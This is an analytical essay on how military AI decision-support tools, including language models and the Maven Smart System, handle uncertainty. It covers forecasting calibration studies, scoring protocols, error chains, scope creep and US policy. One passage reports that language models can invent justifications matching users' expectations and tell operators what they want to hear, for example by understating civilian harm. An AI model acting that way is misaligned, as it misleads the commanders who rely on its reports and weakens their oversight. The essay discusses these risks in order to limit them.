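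Forecasting is closer to the commander's problem than answering quiz questions. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from a betting market, without letting them look anything up. On the later questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always giving the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216, so the Claude models' error was 11% to 15% lower.

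Even that may be generous. The later questions were settled after June 2025, but three of the four Claude models had training data that ran past that date, so they may have seen some of the answers. On the other hand, a military tool would have current reports, and Li and his co-authors expect access to information to improve the results. Their study measures what a model can forecast from memory, as it would have to in a headquarters whose data feeds had failed.

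Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 market questions. Among answers with a stated confidence above 90%, between 15% and 32% were wrong, depending on the model. Nel also concludes that extra reasoning made calibration worse, based mainly on GPT-5.2 having the highest calibration error. However, the instructions asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 seems to have stated its confidence in its own answer instead. When it stated more than 90%, the event happened only about 34% of the time, yet its answer was wrong only about 28% of the time. Both figures can be right only if many of those answers were "no". If so, its calibration error is meaningless, but its share of wrong answers is still valid.

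*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), by contrast, reports strong calibration for GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 on questions about politics and geopolitics, and weaker calibration for other models on entertainment and technology. Taken together, the evidence supports measuring each model on the questions it will have to answer, rather than assuming that language models are overconfident by some fixed amount.

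A headquarters with a poor connection might run a small model on its own computers, and small models need particular care. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A model may contain better information about its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that tracked accuracy well but was almost unrelated to the confidence the model stated, and used it to correct the stated figure. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

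### How officers state and read probabilities

The commander's own probability estimates need checking as well. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges. Statements that the officials considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

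These were quick answers to a survey, and hard questions produce more overconfidence than easy ones. Friedman cites a study of more considered work, 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found the analysts underconfident. But a commander deciding at 21:50 may be working in conditions more like the survey's than the analysts'. The survey also tested a remedy by randomly assigning some officials to spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier groups had been before they answered. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and they improved mainly by becoming more cautious.

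The way someone asks the question also affects the probabilities people give. Friedman asked some officials how likely a statement was to be true, such as that one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and asked others about the opposite statement. The average probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they came to 110%. A staff that asks about each crossing separately may get similarly inflated probabilities, so the commander should give all the probabilities together and make them add up to 100%.

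Words are a poor substitute for numbers because people attach different probabilities to them. Sherman Kent, a senior American intelligence analyst, gave the classic example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). An official estimate in 1951 had called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%, but colleagues who had agreed on the wording had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

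Publishing a key to probability words does not ensure that readers interpret them as defined. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from climate reports. Readers took the terms to be less extreme than the reports' definitions, but understood them better when the numbers appeared beside the words. Numbers do not prevent overconfidence, however. Friedman's officials were also overconfident when they used words, since the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

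Expressing probabilities in numbers rather than words can make decision-makers more careful. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found that national security professionals who were given numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers increased overconfidence, especially among the weaker forecasters. The 2025 survey found no meaningful difference of that kind.

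Showing an AI's confidence does not guarantee better decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that people appropriately relied on the AI more when its confidence was high, but their final decisions did not become more accurate. To improve on the AI's decisions, people also need knowledge it lacks, because a confidence score only helps them judge when to agree with it.

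Readers can mistake a range of uncertainty for a change over time. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*, found that a range of possible temperatures helped people make weather decisions. But when the range was shown as a picture, some mistook its ends for the day's high and low. An officer who sees "water level at 06:00: 2.1 to 2.9 metres" could likewise think that the river will rise and fall by 80 centimetres overnight. The display could instead say "one level, probably between 2.1 and 2.9 metres", which is clumsier but harder to misread.

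*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of giving people sets of possible answers. Paid volunteers classified photographs, emotions in online comments, and names in sentences. Some got no help, some always got the three most likely answers, and others got conformal sets, which were larger when the model was less certain. The two kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often. People with conformal sets were more accurate in all three tasks than those with fixed sets, but neither kind always made people faster than having no help.

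Part of the benefit may have come from shorter lists, since the conformal sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 answers. The participants also worked on cases like those used for calibration, so the trial does not show what happens after conditions change. A set also does not show which of its answers is more likely. A commander choosing between two crossings should therefore see the probabilities next to the set, and how often past forecasts with those probabilities came true.

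### A protocol for the field

A headquarters can measure residual uncertainty with little more than a form and a clerk. Early in the evening, an officer who did not choose the tool writes down a question, a deadline and a complete list of possible answers. The question has to be specific, such as "Which crossing will be open to trucks at 06:00?" rather than "Will the route be all right?" Every number on the form needs a label stating which event it refers to, as the confusion over GPT-5.2's confidence shows.

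The commander enters probabilities before opening the tool's advice and again when making the decision. The clerk saves the tool's own probabilities and its version number. The next morning, the clerk records the outcome, even if the commander overruled the advice. The analyst then calculates logarithmic and Brier scores for all three sets of probabilities and checks their calibration.

The commander's second entry may improve on the first even if the tool didn't help, because new reports arrive during the evening and thinking again may help by itself. To measure the tool's effect, the headquarters needs nights without it, chosen at random, on which the commander makes both entries at the same times. Suppose the average loss falls from 1.45 bits to 1.30 on nights with the tool, and from 1.45 to 1.38 on nights without it. The tool then accounts for 0.08 bits of the 0.15-bit improvement. A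 staff that replays old nights can also compare two versions of a tool on the same questions. Li and colleagues compare their models this way, taking the difference in Brier score on each question, which removes the effect of some questions being harder.

One headquarters cannot collect enough cases on its own, because it will not see 420 independent flood nights. Several headquarters can pool their forms, and replays can add cases quickly. Asking ten questions an evening also produces more data, but answers that depend on the same river are not independent. Until there are enough cases, the result is best reported as a range, such as "between 0.10 bits better and 0.25 bits worse".

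Commanders may object that recording probabilities is artificial, or fear that the scores will end up in their personnel files. The objection about artificiality has some force, because an officer who invents a number to fill a box has not measured anything. Yet the decision already implies a judgement about the odds, and writing it down takes perhaps a minute. The concern about personnel files is more serious. Proper scoring rules reward honest numbers when the questions are fixed, but they do not stop anyone from picking easy questions. A headquarters should therefore use the results to correct the tool and train the staff, and leave them out of promotions. Friedman reports that it took about 20 minutes to survey a whole group, process the answers and give each participant individual results.

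A supplier that claims its tool reduces uncertainty by some percentage should have to report the loss as well as the entropy. In the convoy case, entropy was 40% lower with the tool, but loss was 10% higher on the same nights.

### Enemy intent

The scores above require a known outcome, so they can't be used for what Pfaff would call a mystery. Suppose an enemy brigade is moving towards the river, and the staff wants to know whether its commander means to attack the convoy. If the brigade turns back, the staff may never learn whether the commander changed plans, never planned to attack, or turned back because the convoy took another road.

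The staff can score what each explanation leads it to expect. If the brigade intends to attack, its bridging vehicles should be within ten kilometres of the river by 04:00. Somebody can check that. How much it reveals depends on the alternatives. Suppose the staff gives an attack 30%, and expects the vehicles there with 90% probability if the brigade is attacking and 60% if it is only exercising. Seeing them raises the probability of an attack to

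(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 39%.

A map covered with enemy bridging vehicles looks much more alarming than a rise from 30% to 39%. An enemy that wants to be seen preparing an attack would also move these vehicles, which further weakens the evidence. A staff that forecasts the vehicles' movements well may still be wrong about their purpose, so a good score on such indicators is better evidence that the staff understands enemy movements than that it understands enemy intent.

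Deadlines also make forecasts harder to score. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested language models on the war in the Middle East at 11 moments in its first days, using only the news available at each. The war began after the models' training ended, so they could not have learned the outcomes. The models reasoned more reliably about economics and logistics than about political situations with several actors. Li, Li and Zhou caution that the answer to some of their questions was "not yet" rather than "no". A staff has to distinguish the two when it scores forecasts. A forecast of an attack "soon" can never be proved wrong, so a forecast needs a deadline, but a forecast of an attack by midnight may look wrong at 00:10 and right at 03:00. The form should record the deadline, and the clerk should mark any question that is still unsettled.

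The list of explanations may omit the right one, and no score can correct that directly. Friedman cites the aluminium tubes that Iraq imported before the 2003 invasion. American analysts focused on whether the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for conventional rockets. He recommends weighing several explanations at once, though this works only if the right one is among them. Software that generates explanations quickly could help lengthen the list, but only if the explanations differ by more than the details of the same attack.

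A staff can look for signs that its list is incomplete. If its average loss stays well above its average entropy, events are surprising it more than its own probabilities predict, and either the probabilities or the list is wrong. The staff can also count how often the answer was something nobody had listed. If that happened on three of 38 settled questions, the updating rule for a tool's success rate gives a 4/40, or 10%, chance of "something else" next time. This figure comes only from questions that somebody could settle, and hidden intentions may surprise staffs more often.

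Sometimes the commander does not need to know the brigade's intent. If the convoy should take the north road whether the brigade is attacking, exercising or withdrawing, finding out which would not help with that choice, and the drone can stay with the camp. If one explanation would reverse the choice, the staff should concentrate its reconnaissance on testing that explanation and tell the commander plainly that its probability is a judgement with no track record to support it.

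## How recommendations outgrow what a tool can support

A commander who knows that a probability has no track record can treat it with caution. But commanders can easily lose sight of this as a tool takes on more work, because new kinds of advice usually appear on the same screen as the old ones. A tool's supported scope is the set of tasks, conditions and kinds of output for which there is evidence that it works. Its advice can exceed that scope in four ways.

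- **New conditions.** The testers checked the convoy's tool in autumn floods, and the river now carries spring ice. This is context shift.
- **New tasks.** Somebody asks the software that predicts crossings where the enemy will shell the road.
- **A new kind of output.** A display that described the river starts to predict what will happen there, or to recommend what to do about it.
- **Over-reading.** The software draws a road in green because trucks can pass it, and an officer assumes that somebody has also checked it for mines.

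People were over-reading predictions long before software existed. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) retells Herodotus's story of Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire. The prediction was correct as worded, so a record of the oracle's accuracy would not have protected him, and he needed to ask which empire the oracle meant.

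### From water levels to a departure order

Suppose the convoy's tool begins as a display of river gauges, and the headquarters adds one function at a time.

| What the tool puts out | Evidence the headquarters has | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Middle gauge 2.4 metres at 18:00" | Readings that match a measuring pole | Whether the gauge works in ice |
| "2.1 metres at 06:00" | Forecasts that matched later readings | Nights when a dam upstream released water |
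| "Middle crossing open, 50%" | A record of which crossing opened on past nights | Nights with the present engineering team |
| "Send the convoy to the middle crossing" | The record of those predictions | Mines, bridge loads, how much the commander values the drivers' safety, and a trial with staffs |
| "Depart at 06:00" | Orders in the correct format | Whether drivers, escort and fuel are ready, whether the town can unload, and how to stop the order if news arrives at 05:50 |

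Each addition is small and builds on the output before it, so nobody may notice when the recommendations go beyond the evidence. If an officer approved the display because the gauge readings matched a measuring pole, that check doesn't show whether the tool can recommend departure times reliably.

The departure order also changes what happens when nobody is paying attention. If the tool only recommends a route, the trucks stay where they are until the commander acts. If it sends the order unless somebody objects, the trucks leave when nobody reads the screen at 05:55. Requiring approval before the order is sent avoids this. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Maven works that way with artillery, automatically passing target information and fire orders to the units once a person approves.

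### How errors accumulate

Suppose each of the five steps is right on 95% of nights, the errors are independent, and the convoy needs all five. The chance that everything is right is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

A tool whose five steps each scored 95% in testing can therefore get something wrong on almost one night in four. For the whole chain to be right on 95% of nights, each step has to be right on about 99%.

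A headquarters needs fewer trials to test the whole chain, from gauge to order, than to test each step separately. Showing that the chain is 95% reliable takes 59 runs without a failure, while showing that each of the five steps is 99% reliable takes 299 trials per step without a failure. Testing the chain also catches faults in the connections between steps. Separate tests are still useful for finding out which step failed.

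Separate tests can also make a step look more reliable than it is by giving it correct inputs. If testers typed in the right crossing before checking the route planner, its 95% figure applies only on nights when the crossing is right.

In practice the steps won't be equally good. If the tool names the right crossing on 80% of nights and the other four steps stay at 95%, the whole chain is right on 65% of nights. Perfecting the other four would raise that only to 80%. Developers may still work on them first, because better maps and tidier orders are easier to produce than a better prediction of what engineers will do. That would make the output look more finished but leave most of the error.

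### When errors share a cause

Errors in a real chain are seldom independent. Suppose a broken gauge gives false readings on four nights in a hundred and spoils all five steps on those nights. Each step still fails on 5% of nights, so testing it alone gives the same result as before. On the other 96 nights, each step fails about 1% of the time. The whole chain is therefore right on about 91% of all nights, compared with 77% if the errors were independent.

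A chain of five steps that each fail on 5% of nights is right on 75% of nights if no two errors ever fall on the same night, 95% if all five always do, and otherwise somewhere in between. Shared causes make errors coincide more often, so the chain is right more often than you would calculate by multiplying the five success rates.

A second tool is a much weaker check when its errors share a cause with the first tool's. Suppose the headquarters buys a second tool to check the crossing the first one recommends, and each is wrong on 5% of nights. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one night in 400. If both depend on the same broken gauge, both are wrong on about one night in 25. They would probably recommend the same wrong crossing, and the staff would take their agreement as confirmation.

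A shared cause is also easy to miss in testing. A trial of 40 nights has a 20% chance of including no night with a broken gauge. The tool would appear to be right from end to end on about 95% of nights, and the testers would see no sign of the fault that causes most of each step's errors.

The same reasoning applies across headquarters. Ten staffs using one platform can all make the same mistake on the same night, instead of the different mistakes they would make with their own maps. But sharing one record also keeps planners from working with outdated information. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe target lists kept in separate spreadsheets, where a planner with an old copy may not know that a target has moved to the no-strike list. A shared list removes that danger, though any wrong entry in it reaches everyone at once.

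### The CSET framework

A 2025 CSET report by Probasco, Toner, Burtell and Rudner lists questions for commanders to ask before they use a decision-support tool. The questions cover the tool's scope, its data, and how people and software work together. On scope, the report warns of uncertainty that no tool can remove, such as an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors. Its other three warnings about scope concern how a tool comes to be used beyond what its evidence supports.

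The first problem is context shift, when a tool is used in conditions unlike those it was trained on. When the COVID-19 pandemic changed people's habits in 2020, models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail. Another of the report's examples, which is close to the convoy's problem, is a model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It would not necessarily work in Orenburg in Russia or Liers in Germany, where the landscape looks very different. Probasco and colleagues add that operators can sometimes, but not always, see the performance getting worse. They want testers to try a tool under varied conditions and tell users where it does badly.

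The report also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Weather follows laws that scientists understand fairly well, and instruments measure it constantly, yet forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Human decisions are more complex, and nobody can observe a thought directly. Data can also be very scarce. For example, there may be only a few hundred recorded uprisings to use in predicting the next one. The report therefore recommends extra scrutiny of any prediction unless it has both a well-understood physical basis and directly applicable data. Simulated data is of limited help, because a simulation of social behaviour is only as good as its designers' understanding of that behaviour.

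Sorting predictions into physical and human ones is a sensible way to decide which to check most closely, but it doesn't settle how reliable each one is. Having relevant records matters at least as much. The convoy's river forecast will be wrong on the night somebody opens the dam, even though it predicts something physical. Staff can check predictions about a human decision, such as the engineers' choice, against what happened on past nights.

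The third concern is tools with a flexible or unclear scope. A model that helps officials decide on long-term investments may contain assumptions that make it unsuitable for an urgent decision in the field. Scope also depends on the user. In the report's example, a trained intelligence officer can use a language model's summary of reports because the officer can spot what it missed. Giving the same summary to a senior commander who lacks the background to do this falls outside the supported scope.

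The framework has no pass mark, and the paper acknowledges a lack of exact information about how the surveyed tools work internally. The framework works best as a list of questions whose answers a headquarters then has to test.

### Why language models hide their limits

A program that calculates an aircraft's range takes inputs such as fuel and speed, and offers no way to ask whether to go. A language model accepts any question in ordinary words and nearly always answers. An officer can ask for the water level, then for the crossing most likely to open, then for a departure time, and receive three fluent paragraphs that look alike. The first may repeat a gauge reading while the third has no tested basis.

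Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, look up facts about countries, analyse intelligence, generate courses of action and send commands to a remote vehicle. They worry about this wide range of tasks and about the conversational style, which encourages operators to treat the software as a companion. People may assume that software that writes like a competent officer also has an officer's other abilities.

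Explanations may not reveal the limit either. The report warns that language models can invent justifications that fit the user's expectations but don't reflect how the model reached its answer, and that these make people more likely to accept bad recommendations. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists the related risk that a model tells operators what they want to hear, for instance by understating likely civilian harm.

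Models have improved since the CSET report came out in April 2025, and a better model will answer more questions correctly. But people will also ask it more kinds of questions, and someone still has to test its answers to each kind, because a headquarters that tested 20 tasks has evidence about only those tasks, however good the model is.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference paper by the same group, recommended that any language model in decision support have a defined set of tasks, with clear boundaries around those that testers had validated. The 2025 report recommends software guardrails and clear guidelines on use. The earlier recommendation is stricter and easier to enforce, because an officer can look up whether a task is on the list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's own proposals similarly give language models narrow jobs,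 such as producing a version of a document that partner nations may see.

### Maven's growth

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented example of a military tool whose uses have multiplied. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google, the original partner, left in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir took over, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026).

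| Period | What Maven did | Main kind of output |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Labelled objects in drone footage | Description |
| 2020 to 2022 | Entered the XVIII Airborne Corps's targeting work, after a first test that did not go especially well | Description and recommendation |
| By March 2026 | Combined more than 150 data sources and proposed weapons for targets | Description and recommendation |
| From March 2026 | Became the main software for linking command across the services | Description, recommendation and orders |
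| September 2026 | Took on logistics, supply chains, readiness, budget data, and modelling and simulation | Description and prediction |

The figure of 150 sources and the weapon proposals come from Palantir's public demonstrations, so they show what the company says the product can do. In those demonstrations, yellow outlines mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A commander could assume that a building without a blue outline is unprotected, when the missing outline means only that nobody has marked the building as protected.

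The number of Maven users has grown even faster than the list of functions. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency put it at 20,000 active users in 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that about 50,000 people had used Maven in January and over 100,000 did now (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The two officials may have counted differently, but the number has clearly risen. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

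Officials have given several reasons for the expansion. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg cited the need for stable funding in his March 2026 memo, which ordered that Maven become a formal programme with its own budget line. Mazol pointed to the war with Iran and to demand from commands that had seen what the software could do. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that the war had exposed a need to see the munitions inventory more clearly, according to ExecutiveGov. He told Harper's audience that the department had underestimated how long wars last and was not good at connecting its supply data back to manufacturers. He also said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

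These are good reasons to want the data in one place. They are not evidence that advice based on those data is right.

### Growth in use and evidence of error

The growth in Maven's use is well documented, but there is much less evidence that its recommendations exceed what it can support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the commercial models in such tools "may not have been tested and evaluated sufficiently". That is a fair concern about missing evidence, but it does not show that the models make errors. The officials who promote Maven cite figures for users, targets struck and systems replaced, none of which measures how often its advice is wrong.

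Many of the new uses may be harmless, such as charts of spare parts or budget lines, which an accountant can check against the records. The risk rises when the same data are used to produce forecasts and orders. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose that Maven keep an ammunition order drafted at all times, ready for a commander to send. The order would depend on units' reports of what they have and what they have fired, and those reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The Army is working on better digital reporting, but until it succeeds, even a constantly updated draft could have the wrong quantities.

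Matching weapons to targets is the clearest case for concern. Maven's demonstrations include software that proposes aircraft or launchers and munitions for each target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of AI, judge that such tools are unlikely to do this reliably for planned air strikes, and would limit them there to gathering the information that experienced planners need. The demonstrations are consistent with that judgment if planners treat the proposals as suggestions and check them, or if the software handles artillery better than aircraft. But planners have limited time for checking, and an Air Force experiment has already produced options that used an infrared weapon under a cloudy sky. A published accuracy figure for weapon matching would be more useful than another count of users.

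CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that Maven's designers built it to give a common picture of intelligence and targets, while commanders also need software that plans missions, keeps aircraft apart and coordinates thousands of drones. It says the move to such software gets harder as Maven takes on more, and it recommends that the military build a separate system. The argument is based on Maven's design rather than test results, but it is still a reason to test Maven's command functions separately from its targeting functions.

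### Keeping a tool within its evidence

The simplest control is a one-page written scope that an officer can compare with tonight's question in a minute. It needs to be specific, because "supports river-crossing decisions" would allow almost anything. The scope for the convoy's tool might say that it names the crossing most likely to be open to trucks at 06:00, for this river in flood without ice, with a civilian team. It might also require gauge readings less than an hour old and limit use to version 3.2 and to staff officers who have completed the course. The page should also list what the tool does not do, such as choosing a departure time.

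Software can help by detecting unfamiliar inputs. The easiest method compares each reading with the range in the test records, so that a gauge at 4.9 metres raises a warning if the highest tested level was 4.2. That misses unfamiliar combinations. Suppose the north and middle gauges usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Tonight the north gauge is one standard deviation above its average and the middle gauge is one below. Neither reading is unusual alone. A measure that the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936 allows for the correlation. For two readings it is

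D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²),

where z₁ and z₂ are the distances from average in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. Tonight D² is (1 + 1.8 + 1)/0.19 = 20. If both gauges were one standard deviation high, it would be about 1. For readings that follow a bell curve, a value above 20 comes up about once in 22,000 nights, so a broken gauge or a blocked river is a much likelier explanation than chance.

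A warning of this kind shows that the input is unusual, not necessarily that the advice is wrong. Wrong advice without a warning is more dangerous. If a new engineering team makes different choices on an ordinary-looking night, every input is familiar and no warning appears. Language models are even harder to check because their inputs are free text. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that tools generally don't yet exist to detect AI failures automatically or warn operators when an output is more likely to be wrong, and that even image classifiers can give a wrong answer with high confidence. A headquarters should therefore treat the absence of a warning as only weak evidence that the advice is right.

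When a warning appears, the tool should abstain from making a recommendation, and any later steps that depend on that recommendation must stop too. If the software cannot recommend a crossing but the route planner uses last night's answer instead, the commander receives a complete order that depends on a guess about where to cross.

New functions need fresh tests before anyone relies on them. One way to test a function is to run it in the background. For example, the tool could record a departure time each night for 60 nights, with nobody seeing it until the next day, when an officer would check whether the drivers, fuel and escort would have been ready. This takes little effort and puts no convoy at risk, although it cannot show how a staff would respond to the advice. The headquarters also has to define what counts as new. A different river, a different kind of output, a different group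 of users or a connection to another system should count, because each can invalidate the old evidence.

Logs should include questions as well as answers, so that reviewers can check whether people stay within the written scope. If a clerk takes a random sample of 60 questions from the month's log and finds 15 outside the scope, the share for the whole month is probably between 15% and 38%. A figure that high might mean that officers need training, or that they have a real need outside the scope and the tool should be properly tested for that use.

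Finally, someone needs the authority to withdraw one of a tool's functions without switching off the rest. Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a tool, and make every deployment reversible. They also want units to recertify regularly and have an officer record errors and report them upward. Their model is the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that can defend a ship automatically. Crews may enable its automatic mode only under strict conditions.

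A deployment can be hard to reverse. Once Maven has replaced an older system, a unit that loses a Maven function may have nothing to go back to. The Pentagon took months to replace one company's language model. A headquarters that may want to withdraw a function needs to keep an alternative working and practise using it, even if the alternative is three officers and a paper map.

All of this slows adoption, and some people think the delay is the greater danger. Bondar and Mande argue that indefinite caution carries its own risk, because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want new functions in command centres during real operations, so that users can report faults to engineers. Running a function in the background answers much of this objection, since it can be done during real operations from the first day. It doesn't help when a headquarters immediately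 needs a function that nobody has tested. The commander may reasonably use it anyway, but should understand that its advice is untested and record it as such.

### The dispute over Directive 3000.09

In a memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that US policy does not cover decision-support tools. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and its January 2023 revision did not change it radically, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Rosen and Anderson-Samways say the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. They think this gap rests on a mistaken assumption that such software preserves human judgement because a person makes the final decision.

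The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, in its 2023 version, mostly does not cover decision-support tools. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more human input. A tool that recommends a target to a person does not do that. But the directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Under its definition, these weapons may use autonomy to find, identify and prioritize potential targets and to cue operators to them. Target-recommending software inside a missile battery is therefore covered. Software in a headquarters that does the same job for many units probably is not, although the distinction is less clear when it can pass an approved order directly to the guns.

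The directive may also have changed since 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A new version could close the gap, so the argument applies only to the 2023 text.

Other rules already apply to decision-support tools. The law of armed conflict binds a commander whatever software the staff uses. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for explicit, well-defined uses, testing within those uses throughout a system's life, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Together, these principles come close to a rule that a tool's recommendations must stay within what it can support. According to CSIS, NSPM-11 requires AI systems themselves, as well as weapons, to be controllable, meaning that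 people can monitor a system's results and correct them. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard way to assess AI models.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon software instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, requires people to review AI-written code and developers to record which models and versions they used. Its AI provisions cover how software is written and tested, so developers who follow them would catch a bug in the convoy tool's code, but not a bad recommendation from code that works as intended.

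"Uncovered" is therefore too strong, though the underlying complaint is valid. The ethical principles are sound, but they don't specify who must test a new function, how well it must perform, or who can stop it. The weapons directive is more specific about testing and review, but it mostly applies to weapons rather than decision-support tools.

Reformers disagree about how to change the directive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend it to require a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, careful human review of each such target at every stage, readable logs of the model's reasoning, and legal reviews of the tools. Bondar and Mande would redefine an autonomous weapon to include software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. That definition would exclude a tool whose advice a person approves, but they also write that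 the directive should cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes defining AI weapons to include AI used for advising. An article on the legal site Just Security argues that the directive needs tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, since people already confuse the existing terms.

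There are good reasons not to extend the definition of "weapon" to cover advice. The definition would then include software with very different risks, and it would have to work for both a drone and a ranked list. Review of every target at every stage could also become a formality when there are many targets, unless the rule limits their number.

Most of these remedies also concern the use of force. Even a much broader weapons directive would not cover a tool for relief convoys, or most of Maven's new work in logistics, readiness and budgets. A rule for those uses could instead require fresh evidence whenever a tool moves from describing to predicting, or from predicting to recommending, with more evidence required where an error would do more harm. A budget chart would need very little evidence, far less than an order that sends drivers past a minefield.
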